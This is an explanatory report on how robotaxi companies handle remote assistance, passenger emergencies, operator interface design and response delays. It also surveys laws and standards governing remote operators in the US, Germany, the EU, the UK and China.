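The best argument for an emergency stop is that passengers sometimes see a danger that the ADS has missed. Elliot Slade and his fiancée could see the cones and trucks as their Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone for about 20 seconds. A car braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, stops from 70 mph in about six seconds and 100 metres. If the couple had pressed a stop button within five seconds, the car could have stopped about halfway through those 20 seconds. They would still have been in a construction zone with police behind them, but probably in less danger than at 70 mph.

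In its early Austin service, Tesla gave the safety monitor in the front seat a "Stop in Lane" button to stop the car immediately, while riders had only "Pull Over" and "Support", according to Not Tesla App's *How to Restart Your Tesla, Reboot or Reset Your Frozen Screen*. Teslarati describes a monitor pressing the button when the car seemed to have trouble with a UPS truck that was parking in front of it. But unlike most passengers, the monitor was there to watch the road.

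An emergency stop could also connect directly to the car's own systems, so it would work without a mobile signal and would not be delayed by other requests. This would not have helped the stranded passengers in Wuhan who could not reach support, because their cars had already stopped.

The main argument against letting passengers stop the car is that stopping can create a new danger. A car that halts on a freeway, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Sudden braking can also hurt the people inside. In February 2020, a driverless shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked sharply from about 7 mph in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from her seat. US regulators then suspended passenger rides in the company's shuttles. The shuttle had braked by itself, but a stop triggered by a passenger could have the same effect on anyone not wearing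 a seat belt.

Passengers may also stop the car by mistake or as a prank. Waymo warns riders that its cars may brake more suddenly than they are used to, so a new rider could easily mistake normal driving for a fault. MOIA, a German ride service, is testing automated vans with safety drivers on board. The vans have a red SOS/Stop button above the seats. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* says the button connects passengers to the control centre and that misuse may get them excluded from the trial. It does not say whether the button also stops the van.

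Mistaken stops could outnumber useful ones, even if they are rare. As an invented example, suppose passengers see a danger the ADS has missed on one trip in 100,000 and press the button in time in half of those cases, while someone presses it by mistake on one trip in 1,000. Over the 400,000 weekly trips that Waymo reported in February 2026, these rates would produce two useful stops and 400 mistaken ones. The button would reduce harm only if the average useful stop prevented more than 200 times as much harm as the average mistaken stop caused. That seems likely on a quiet street, where a mistaken stop delays the trip by a few seconds, but much less likely on a freeway.

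Lifts and trains have had similar problems. The American lift code allows a stop switch inside an enclosed passenger lift only if it needs a key or is behind a locked cover, which leaves ordinary passengers with an alarm and a voice line. Under European rules for new trains, when a passenger pulls the alarm, the driver has about ten seconds to respond before the brakes apply automatically. A driver who responds in time can keep going to a better place to stop, such as beyond a tunnel. If the train is just leaving a platform, where someone may be caught in a door, it brakes immediately.

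A robotaxi could follow the European approach by stopping immediately at low speed and pulling over at high speed, roughly as Tesla's lever does. The weakness is that the ADS would take the place of the train driver. On a freeway, the passenger may be pressing the button because the ADS has misread the road, and it would use the same reading to choose where to pull over. This compromise seems reasonable for city streets, but it would give passengers the least protection in a case like Slade's.

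The three companies' rider documents do not include figures on how often passengers ask for a stop or how often those requests are justified. A staged-ride experiment could provide some of this data by mixing real hazards with harmless but surprising manoeuvres and recording which ones make passengers press the button.

### Passengers who are asleep or ill

An unconscious passenger can't use stop buttons or on-screen explanations. The Los Angeles Times reports that Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote employee repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. He woke to find firefighters opening the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

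Emergency crews in Austin call these passengers "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025. The companies do not publish figures, so the share of trips that end this way is unknown.

Remote staff can talk to the passenger and look through the cabin camera, but they cannot shake someone's shoulder, and the camera may not show whether a person is breathing. If staff cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. About 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital. Staff who always assumed the passenger was asleep would usually be right, but in Austin they would have left about three people without an ambulance they needed.

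Calling 911 is therefore defensible, even though it usually sends a crew to someone who only needs waking. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service, told the city council in April that the calls take up a lot of resources. The companies could send their own roadside staff to check on passengers, but this would be dangerous if it delayed an ambulance for someone seriously ill. Kasendar's case raises that concern. The article does not say when the employee first tried to wake him, but if he had stopped breathing, an hour would have been far too long.

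Remote monitoring can work better when the passenger is awake. In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote employee called to check on her, then contacted 911.

Kasendar says the experience made him more likely to use Waymo, because the response made him feel safer.

### Passengers threatened from outside

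People can easily trap a car that will not drive towards them. Waymo will not tell a car to leave while someone is standing nearby, and this rule left a rider named Fulop stranded, able only to stay on the phone and wait, according to Hoodline (2026). Hoodline lists earlier cases in San Francisco, including a man who covered a car's sensors with passengers inside, vandals who spray-painted a car carrying three women, and men who blocked a lone rider's car and tried to get her phone number.

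Waymo told the Anchorage Daily News in 2024 that such incidents were "extremely rare", but gave no figures. In a 2024 version of its help pages, Waymo tells passengers who feel threatened to call 911. It says the car may stay where it is until police arrive and may speak to bystanders through an external speaker.

The rule against moving is sensible because a remote operator looking at camera images may not be able to tell an attacker from a bystander, or see whether someone's foot is under a wheel. But an attacker who knows the rule can stop the car from leaving by standing close to it. A taxi driver might reverse, edge forward or sound the horn, and would take responsibility for the risk. After a man pulled a knife outside a Waymo with a rider stuck inside, Koopman told Gazetteer SF that human drivers are "the captain of the ship", and asked who has that role when a computer can only navigate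 traffic.

When someone outside the car threatens a passenger, an emergency stop could increase the danger, and so could pulling over while another car follows. If the car can still move, changing the destination to a busy, well-lit place is probably safer. If it can't, staying inside with the doors closed and calling 911 will often be safer than getting out, unless the attacker is already breaking in.

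### Children and disabled passengers

Children may find it harder to decide whether to stay in a stopped car, and the companies set different age limits. Tesla does not allow children under 13 in the Cybercab. Waymo normally requires passengers to be 18 to ride alone, but it offers accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix and Nashville. After a collision, Waymo may contact a teenager's parents, who will know less about the scene than the teenager does. Zoox makes parents and guardians responsible for seating their children safely.

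Some disabled passengers cannot easily get out and move to safety. The Cybercab can carry a small folded wheelchair in its trunk, but there is no driver to fetch it. In a Zoox, a walker or folding wheelchair stays within reach on the cabin floor, but this may leave room for fewer people. Zoox lets riders contact staff by text, which should help deaf passengers, but staff confirm requests to pull over by speaking through the car's audio system. A passenger who cannot hear or answer them might wait longer for the car to stop, or might appear to remote staff to be asleep.

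Leaving the car can also be difficult when the car is working properly. Sam Schwartz told Business Insider that Waymo ended his ride early because of a planned protest and suggested that he take an Uber or Lyft. The company refunded the fare, but he had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who has health problems that make it hard for her to walk far.

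## Which displays and procedures help people during a delay?

A remedy for one kind of delay may not help with another. An operator steering a car remotely needs help with video that arrives late, while a passenger whose car is thirtieth in the queue for remote help needs a shorter queue, or at least an honest estimate of the wait. Most of the experiments below deal with transmission delay, which is usually the smallest part of a wait for advice.

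### Drawing where the car will be

A predictive display estimates where the car will be when the operator's command arrives and draws that position over the delayed video. The simplest kind assumes the car keeps its current speed and direction, so it draws the car ahead by the distance it would travel during the delay.

If the car brakes or turns during the delay, the drawing of its predicted position is wrong by about half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the delay. For a car braking at 3 metres per second squared, the error is about 3 centimetres after 150 ms, 38 centimetres after 500 ms and almost 10 metres after 2.56 seconds. Simple predictions are therefore least accurate during long delays and sharp manoeuvres, when the operator needs them most. More elaborate displays also use the commands that the operator has already sent. But predicting the car's position does not correct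 the positions of other road users. With a 500 ms delay, a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb half a second ago still appears on the kerb, although they have walked about 0.7 metres.

*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) reviews several earlier tests and adds a new one with a 150 ms delay. Løland's *A low-cost predictive display for teleoperation* covers the test with a 700 ms delay. In *Every Move You Make* (2026), Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues used a simulated robot and a delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum time for a signal to travel to the Moon and back.

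| Delay | Task | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 ms, varying | Cornering and lane changes at 10 km/h | Less deviation from the path |
| 150 ms | Simulated city driving by 29 students | No improvement in performance or workload |
| 500 ms | Simulated driving of an uncrewed ground vehicle | 29% faster, with 35% less deviation from the path |
| 700 ms | Driving into a marked target zone | 20% better performance, no significant change in workload |
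| 2.56 s | Steering a simulated robot, by 24 novices | Shorter task time and lower workload |

The display offset only part of the delay's effect in the 500 ms test. Without it, drivers went 30% slower than with no delay and strayed from the path 148% more. With it, they were still about 10% slower and strayed about 60% more.

In the city-driving test, the students did not do significantly worse at 150 ms than at 50 ms, so the display had little to correct. The display did help at similar delays in the 10 km/h test, perhaps because cornering depends more on knowing exactly where the car is. City driving also involves deciding whether to overtake or stop for a changing light, and an outline of the car doesn't help much with those decisions. Real delays may also be longer than 150 ms. In the real car in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, a camera image took 202 ms on average just to appear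 on the operator's screen.

Cardinaels and colleagues also tested a display that showed only when each command would take effect. It had no measurable benefit, but a display that drew the robot's path made people rely less on the "move and wait" approach. People seem to need to see where the vehicle will go, and knowing how late the picture is does not tell them. The participants were novices steering a slow robot, with a delay far longer than any robotaxi company reports.

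Sending less detailed video can reduce transmission delay on a weak connection, but operators may take longer to respond. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reacted more slowly to heavily compressed video. They recommend treating delay and picture quality as separate things to adjust.

### Choosing a path instead of steering

An operator can avoid much of the steering problem by telling the car what to do and leaving the steering to the ADS. *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) points out that this requires a vehicle that can drive itself, whereas a predictive display does not.

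In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a tablet interface with commands such as "Bypass from Left" and "Progress Slowly". They tried it on 14 experts, 12 of whom had operated uncrewed ground vehicles, many of them in the army. The experts clicked through a prototype of 175 still screens covering a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road. All but one thought guiding a car with such commands was realistic and desirable.

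The prototype scored 2.78 for usability on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), close to the average of 2.82 from 21 earlier studies of other systems. It scored worse than average for information quality. Several experts wanted to know whether "Progress Slowly" would move the car a fixed distance or keep it rolling. One objected that drawing a path creates "something static in a dynamic world". Nothing on the screens moved, so the study cannot show how well the commands work with real traffic or a real delay.

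*Introducing ROADS* gives better evidence about performance, because its 23 participants guided simulated cars that moved. They chose from paths the software suggested, placed waypoints, or drew a trajectory with the mouse.

| Measure | Choosing a path | Placing waypoints | Drawing a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Workload, out of 20 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Fewest inputs needed per request without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |

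Choosing a path did best on every measure in the table. *Introducing ROADS* reports lower satisfaction with this method in its abstract but higher satisfaction in its results section, probably because low scores on that scale were good. The researchers deliberately left out transmission delay, so the experiment shows that choosing a path is easier but doesn't show that it works over a poor connection. They also assumed that the software could always suggest a usable path, which may not be true when a car needs help because it can't find one.

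In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024), eight experts rated six ways of helping a car, including how well each would cope with an unstable network. Correcting what the software has perceived ranked first, choosing a suggested path second, and direct steering last. The experts reasoned that a single instruction is less vulnerable than a continuous stream of steering commands. This is plausible, but they were giving opinions on five recorded scenarios without doing any driving.

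Overall, the experts preferred shared control, in which the operator steers and the software overrides dangerous inputs. They ranked it only fifth of six for coping with the network, but thought it would work in the widest range of situations. For a left turn across busy traffic, they clearly preferred it to giving instructions. Four of Tener and Lanir's experts likewise wanted a steering wheel at the busy junction. But gaps in traffic close quickly, so a delayed picture does the most harm there. Giving instructions avoids the delay problem mainly when the scene stays still.

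Commands may save less operator time than they seem to. Brecht and colleagues' experts assumed that an operator could disconnect immediately after giving some kinds of instruction. Tener and Lanir think the operator has to watch until the car has carried out the command, which seems safer, and they say it is unclear whether commands save time at all.

### The four ETRI guidelines

After finding that a poor connection affected both operators and passengers, Han and colleagues proposed four guidelines:

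- draw the car's projected path on the operator's screen
- let operators give goals, such as "Change Lane", in place of continuous steering
- tell operators clearly when the connection and control have recovered, so that they start looking around more widely again
- tell passengers that the car is aware of the lag, is adjusting its safety margins and, later, is stable again.

Their experiment did not test any of these designs, but they plan to test them in later studies. The experiments above give some support for the first two guidelines. The other two are based mainly on what gaze and heartbeat might mean. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025) gives a little indirect support for telling operators about the connection. In this simulator study, participants who noticed a change in delay without being told seemed more frustrated.

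### What happened when an alert was missing

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied people who watched several driverless cars at once and decided which ones needed help. Participants intervened more often without a visual alert, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems.

Each of the 24 participants did four 15-minute trials, watching videos from three, five, seven or nine simulated cars on a 50-inch screen. Each video had a timer beside it showing how long the car had been stationary, and a short message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". A coloured border showed the car's own assessment of its situation. In many stops, the border turned amber after 10 seconds.

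At the end of each trial, the researchers made one car stop for much longer than 10 seconds without the border changing. Half of these stops were meant to prompt an intervention, and the rest were harmless. In both cases, participants were significantly more likely to call for help in trials that didn't use the alert. The alert therefore prevented unnecessary interventions, but also some that may have been needed.

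Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a car sits still, and that the alert reassured them that the car was aware of its situation. The colours could be a simpler explanation. According to the instructions, green meant that the car was moving, and amber meant that it had stopped, probably only temporarily. If the border stayed green while the car stood still, the display contradicted the video, and calling for help was a sensible response to what looked like a fault.

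Another reason for caution is that each participant saw only four stops without the alert, two of each kind, always at the end of a trial. The participants also monitored cars and passed problems to someone else, whereas most robotaxi operators answer requests that the cars send.

The text messages seem to have mattered more than the border. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the car requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. They also intervened more often the longer a car had been stationary. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when the message did not change and participants could not see what was happening in the cabin.

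Bogg and Birrell conclude that a car should confirm when all is well and give no message when it is unsure. That seems risky because a broken display would also show no message. Participants responded reliably to explicit requests, so the car should probably make one when it is unsure.

### Helping the operator give a better answer

The case made here for the next five measures comes from incidents, arithmetic and research in other fields, not from trials with remote operators.

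**A short replay** would show what happened just before the request, such as whether a lorry had been parked for a while or had just pulled up. The car could send the clip while its request was in the queue, so the operator would not have to wait for it. An eight-second clip played at double speed would take four seconds to watch. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars and 70 operators, four more seconds per request would add nearly a minute to the average delay once a queue had formed, so operators should be able to skip the replay. It also needs a clear label, because someone could mistake it for live video. Even a labelled replay could mislead an operator. In Austin, it might have shown three cars driving past the school bus, which would have suggested that nothing required them to stop.

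**Neutral wording** avoids suggesting an answer when the operator is asked what they can see. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, students watched films of car crashes and estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates averaged 40.8 mph when the question used the verb "smashed into" and 31.8 mph when it used "contacted". The students were answering from memory, so the effect may be smaller for an operator looking at the scene. A question should also be about only one thing, unlike the Austin prompt. "What are this bus's signals doing?" would be better, with "stop arm out or red lights flashing", "signals off" and "not a school bus" as possible answers.

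**An "unsure" button** lets an operator say that the picture isn't good enough. Suppose operators see clearly in 95% of cases and have to guess in the rest, and half their guesses are wrong. They would give a wrong answer 2.5% of the time, and the button could turn most of those errors into delays. But operators may avoid the button if their employer judges them on speed and counts its use against them.

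**Time stamps on the video** would help an operator notice a frozen picture. Several of Tener and Lanir's experts said the video held their attention so strongly that they might miss warnings at the edge of the screen, so the picture's age should appear on the video itself. A workstation that refused any answer based on a picture older than a set limit would be safer still.

With **a second check**, another operator would answer high-risk questions without seeing the first answer. If each operator is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong 0.04% of the time. But a blurred picture could mislead them both. If half of all mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong about 1% of the time, which is half the error rate of one operator. If they disagree, the car should stay where it is, provided it has stopped somewhere safe.

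If 5% of requests led to an answer that released a car from a cautious stop, checking only those answers would add about 5% to operators' work, which they could manage on a quiet day.

### Who should get help first?

Triage, or answering requests in order of urgency, does not reduce the total wait when every request takes equally long. Suppose one operator has ten requests that take 30 seconds each, and the last is from a car blocking an ambulance. Moving that request to the front saves the car four and a half minutes and makes each of the other nine wait 30 seconds longer, so the total stays the same. This is clearly worthwhile, but low-priority requests also need a maximum wait, or new urgent requests could keep pushing them back.

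Tener and Lanir describe a queue that ranks requests by urgency and other features, then matches them to suitable operators, but their study did not test it. In *Introducing ROADS*, participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, and one wanted the screen to switch automatically to the most urgent car. This suggests that software should do most of the sorting. The software would need data on which cars are blocking others and how long each car has waited.

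Grouping requests can save much more work. If 40 cars report the same dark traffic signal and each request takes 30 seconds, answering them separately takes 20 minutes of operator time, while confirming once that the signal is out takes 30 seconds. But one wrong answer would reach all 40 cars. Operators should therefore share facts that stay true for a while, such as "this signal is out", and give them an expiry time. Whether a particular car can go still depends on the traffic in front of it at that moment.

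Cars could also send requests earlier. A car that detects a dark traffic signal 150 metres away at 25 mph has about 13 seconds before reaching it, which is enough time to receive an answer that takes ten seconds. In *Introducing ROADS*, each car still had 200 metres of planned path when it sent its request, or about six seconds at its starting speed of 120 km/h. Earlier requests hide the delay from passengers, but they don't reduce the operators' work. They may increase it, because some cars would request help with problems they could have resolved on arrival.

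Cars that can proceed without help don't have to join the queue for it, as Waymo intended when it reduced its cars' requests after the blackout. A car that can't proceed can still make the wait less harmful to others by pulling over on its own, if there is somewhere to do so. In many of the incidents discussed in *When Stopping Fails*, first responders had to contact remote staff or disable the automation themselves. They might not have needed to do either if the car had already cleared the lane.

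### What should the car tell its passengers?

A useful message tells passengers what the car is doing, whether anyone has been asked to help, how long the wait may be, and what happens next. The fourth ETRI guideline covers the car's condition but not the length of the wait or what the passenger should do.

Research on other kinds of waiting gives some support for telling passengers how long a delay will last. In a 1996 experiment by Michael Hui and David Tse, people waited for a computer service. Telling them the expected wait or their place in the queue made a significant difference when the wait was longer, but not when it was short. Estimates may become useful sooner in a robotaxi, where passengers are waiting in traffic.

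The message also has to change as the wait goes on. One of Bogg and Birrell's participants said that as time passed without new information, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction. A passenger could easily conclude the same.

Tener and Lanir suggest that a passenger could also help by describing something the cameras can't see, or even by getting out to move a branch. Describing the scene seems reasonable if the passenger is willing. Asking someone to step into the road is much harder to justify, and some passengers are children, ill or drunk.

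### Three minutes at a dark traffic signal

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger stops at a junction where the traffic lights are out. The screen shows the passenger the message "We'll be moving shortly." The operator eventually receives the question "Is it safe to proceed?" These messages and the replacements below are invented.

| Time | What is happening | Passenger's screen | Operator's screen |
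|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The car stops | "The traffic lights are out. The car has stopped to check the junction." | Nothing |
| 0:05 | The request joins the queue | "We've asked our staff to help. Please keep your seat belt on, as the car may move at any time." | Queue entry: "Dark signal. Car in traffic lane. One passenger." |
| 1:00 | The request is still waiting | "Our staff are busy. We expect to move in 1 to 4 minutes. Tap here to talk to someone." | Queue entry, now higher in the list |
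| 2:20 | An operator opens the request | "A member of staff is looking at the junction now." | "Stopped for 2 min 20 s. Live video, 0.2 s old. What is controlling traffic here?" |
| 2:40 | The operator answers | "Staff have replied. The car will go when the way is clear." | "Answer received. The car is waiting for a gap." |
| 3:00 | The car moves | "We're on our way. Your arrival time has changed." | "Crossing now. This session will close when the car is clear." |

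The operator could choose "nothing, the signal is out", "a working signal", "a person directing traffic" or "unsure". The new question asks for a more lasting fact instead of the original's judgement about safety, which could quickly go out of date. It leaves the automated driving system to find a gap in traffic. If someone is directing traffic, the operator needs to stay connected.

The passenger's estimated wait should be based on the current queue, not on an average day. The car should announce that it has asked for help only after the operations centre confirms receiving the request. If the connection fails, the car should show a message stored on board: "We've lost contact with our staff. The car is trying to reconnect. Please stay seated unless you're in danger." A passenger who reads this at least knows to try calling from their own phone.

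## What do laws and standards require of remote help?

Rules on remote help are more specific about who may do the job than about how quickly operators must respond. California requires companies to report their delays to the state but sets no maximum. China has set a minimum number of remote staff per car. German and EU rules cover contact with passengers.

| Rules | Status | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
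| California's autonomous vehicle regulations | Adopted 28 April 2026, with parts taking effect in stages | Testing and commercial service |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act, autonomous driving sections | In force since July 2021 | Driverless cars with a human "technical supervisor" |
| Germany's remote driving ordinance | In force since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial | Remote driving |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Became law in May 2024, with full implementation planned for late 2027 | Approval of cars and licensing of operators |
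| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Adopted August 2022 and since amended | Technical approval of fully automated vehicles |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Draft approved by a working party in January 2026 and due for a final vote that June | Safety management, testing and monitoring |
| China's transport safety guidelines | Issued on a trial basis in December 2023 | Commercial transport, including robotaxis |

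The United States has no federal standard for remote operators. A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The closest thing to a federal rule applies only to Zoox, which told Markey that its exemption from federal vehicle standards expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements.

California's rules are the most detailed in the United States. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), applies the same requirements for remote staff to commercial services as to tests. According to Teamsters (2026), a union sued the DMV in August over driverless trucks, so the rules for trucks may still change.

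### Who may be a remote operator?

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, much as J3016 does, and sets far stricter conditions for remote drivers.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | None specified |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the past three years | Valid |
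| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | None specified |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces it | None specified |
| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |
| Power over the car | Can stop and immobilise it | Can stop and immobilise it |

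This division is based on who performs the driving task, which Koopman considers the wrong test of responsibility. California would class a person answering the question that a Waymo car sent from Austin as an assistant, so Waymo would not have to describe how it manages that person's fatigue.

Companies have filled this gap in different ways. Interiano wrote that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's staff work shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes and must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Without published error rates, we cannot tell whether the longer shifts lead to more wrong answers.

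The last row of the table may matter most. An assistant in California must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. An assistant who realises that an answer was wrong can therefore limit the damage, provided they are still watching that car and have not moved on to another.

Germany's 2022 ordinance asked for technical supervisors of driverless cars to have a technical background, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. These supervisors can approve manoeuvres and deactivate a car, but they do not steer it. A technical background could help them understand a fault in the car, though it seems less relevant to deciding whether a bus is loading children. Germany's newer remote driving ordinance treats the remote operator as the car's driver.

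The UK Act puts the main duty on a company, the licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems when a car travels with nobody in charge on board. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations.

### Overseas staff and foreign licences

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that, of the seven companies, only Waymo had remote operators overseas, and only Waymo had a substantial share of operators without a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local licence. The office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US driving exam, because road rules differ. It also thinks overseas work adds cybersecurity risks, since foreign data laws may apply.

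In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that its staff in the Philippines must have clean driving records, pass drug tests and speak English at an upper-intermediate level, and that it trains them in local road rules. Only its US-based team deals with collisions and the police. Waymo also says that it encrypts its connections and that an outside audit of its remote assistance included cybersecurity.

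Markey's concern about road rules is reasonable, because operators answer questions about the meaning of signs and signals, and not all places require drivers to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. His office also asks whether the operator in the Austin school bus case held a US licence. The operator probably did, since they worked in Michigan and Waymo's letter describes the local-licence policy only for its overseas staff. If so, a US licence was not enough to prevent the best-documented mistake.

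A licence requirement also excludes some people who might do the job well. Someone who cannot press a pedal may still be able to judge whether a lane is closed. Motional told Markey's office that all its operators hold US licences except a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. California requires every remote assistant to hold a valid licence, and the section on assistants contains no exception for disability.

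The same section does not require licences to be from the US or assistants to work there. Companies must record which jurisdiction issued each licence, which suggests that California accepts licences from elsewhere. Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines therefore seems compatible with these provisions, although Markey's office objects to it.

### How much delay do the rules allow?

A company that applies to run driverless cars in California must give the state a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is not unreasonably dangerous. The safety case has to cover:

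- what prompts a request for remote assistance, and the response times
- what data the assistant sees, and how it supports situation awareness
- the average and maximum transmission delays between car and assistant
- the tests showing that the service works safely despite those delays.

These requirements cover much of what Markey had asked the companies to reveal. Aurora and Tesla did not give his office an average or worst-case delay, but a company seeking a driverless permit in California must give both to the state's DMV. The rules do not limit either figure, so a company with a maximum delay of two seconds could still qualify if it persuaded the department that its cars handle such delays safely.

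This flexibility makes sense for advice, because the delay that matters depends on the question. It also lets each company propose its own safe limit, which Markey's office complains about. A rule could instead limit how old the picture an operator uses to answer can be, with a different limit for each type of question.

German law requires the car to tell its technical supervisor, with "sufficient" time in reserve, that it needs approval for an alternative manoeuvre or that someone should deactivate it. The law doesn't give a number for this time. This is closer to the takeover research, in which the time a person needs depends on the situation. But "sufficient" is hard to enforce unless someone measures how long supervisors take.

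Markey's office states that no research or federal standard has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. This still appears to be true in December 2026. California's April rules require disclosure and testing, but they are not a federal standard. The best-known experiments with delays of around 300 ms tested people who were steering, so they do not establish a limit for people giving advice. *Introducing ROADS* tested advice but deliberately left out transmission delay.

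The lack of a threshold does not show that delay in advice is harmless. Researchers could test whether it is by asking operators the same questions with images delayed by different amounts, in scenes that change at different speeds, and counting the answers that would have been dangerous by the time they reached the car. They would probably find a different threshold for each kind of question.

### Staffing and response times

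California requires companies to describe how they assign requests and decide how many assistants must be available, but it does not set a minimum number. The section on assistants also doesn't require these methods to cope with a particular event, such as a citywide power cut.

China's guidelines are much more prescriptive. A fully driverless taxi may operate with a remote safety officer if the city government agrees, but there must be at least one officer for every three cars. Under this rule, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026 would have needed at least 1,000 people on duty with every car in service, compared with the about 70 that Waymo had.

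The ratio of operators to cars makes a large difference when many cars need help at once. Suppose every car in a fleet requests help at the same moment and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. With one operator for every three cars, the last car gets its answer after 90 seconds. With 70 operators for 3,000 cars, it waits over 21 minutes. But one operator for every three cars would mean 1,000 operators for a fleet of 3,000. On an ordinary day most of them would have nothing to do, and bored staff may be slow to notice a request. The operators' jobs may also differ between the two cases, since Waymo's operators do not monitor cars between requests.

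A regulator can easily check a fixed ratio, but the ratio does not account for how often cars request help. All seven companies refused to give Markey that information. Tesla's published reply omits the question, going from item 1(b) to item 1(d). Nuro wrote that the details he requested could create security vulnerabilities or disclose proprietary information.

Markey's office treats frequent requests for remote help as evidence that a car is less autonomous than its maker claims. That may be unfair to a company whose cars ask for confirmation as a precaution. The possible unfairness is a reason to publish separate figures for requests the car needed answered and requests it resolved alone, but it does not justify withholding all the figures.

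California sets its firmest time limits for dealing with the emergency services. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

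These limits address one of the worst failures during the San Francisco blackout, when a city dispatcher spent most of a 53-minute call on hold. Their effect will depend on what counts as a response. If an employee picks up after 20 seconds and then puts the caller on hold, the company may have met the limit without helping anyone. The two-minute limit has a similar weakness, because a car stuck at a dark traffic signal cannot leave when ordered to. Neither limit covers the time a car waits for a remote operator's answer.

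### When contact fails

A remote operator can't stop a car that has lost its connection, so the car needs its own response. German law requires a driverless car that loses its radio link to the technical supervisor to put itself into a minimal risk condition. Under such a rule, some cars will stop when they could have carried on safely.

Motional brings the car to a safe state, while Waymo lets it drive on to a suitable place. Both practices could satisfy a rule like Germany's, depending on how long the car may take to stop. Waymo's is probably better for a car in a tunnel, but Motional's leaves less time in which nobody can reach the car.

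A rule that requires a car to stop when it loses contact with remote help may not account for many cars losing contact at once. If a network fails across a city, every car that follows the rule will stop at about the same time. Together they could block a main road, even if each stops in a reasonable place.

German law also requires the car to check its supervisor's instructions. If a manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and move to a minimal risk condition. The seven US companies voluntarily give similar assurances. The Austin case exposed a weakness in those assurances, and the German legal duty has the same weakness.

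### What must passengers be told or able to do?

The EU regulation requires that passengers in a fully automated vehicle have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The automated driving system then chooses how and where to stop, as it does when a Waymo rider asks to pull over. If the vehicle's design relies on a remote operator, passengers must also have a way to call that person.

German law requires the technical supervisor to contact passengers immediately when a car enters a minimal risk condition. This duty would have helped passengers on the night of the Wuhan stoppage, when some spent half an hour trying to reach anyone, if Baidu had enough staff to fulfil it. But the duty begins only once the car has reached that condition, so it may not cover a passenger whose car has paused in a traffic lane while it waits for remote help.

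In California, a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, handles much of the regulation that concerns passengers and reviews each robotaxi company's passenger safety plan. Waymo submitted an updated plan in January 2026, and in May it added procedures to protect riders during operational disruptions and to keep unaccompanied minors out of its cars (CPUC, 2026). Because each company writes its own plan, protections can differ between services.

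Under the UK Act, officials who grant permits for automated passenger services must consider whether a service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled people. This requirement could eventually lead to better designs, but it does not entitle a disabled passenger in a stopped car to any particular kind of help.

### The industry's standard and Waymo's audit

Where the law sets no requirements, the companies refer to their own guidance. The main document is the voluntary 2023 best practice on remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body. Aurora, a member, says it led the effort to define remote assistance as separate from remote control. According to Interiano, the document limits remote staff to giving information and advice, leaves the ADS to determine how to carry out a suggestion safely, and gives guidance on training and on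 responding to a request.

In 2025, TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against this document and confirmed that it complied. As far as Waymo knows, this was the first such audit. The auditors checked whether staff were assisting the cars or driving them, and spent several days at one of Waymo's centres watching training and daily work.

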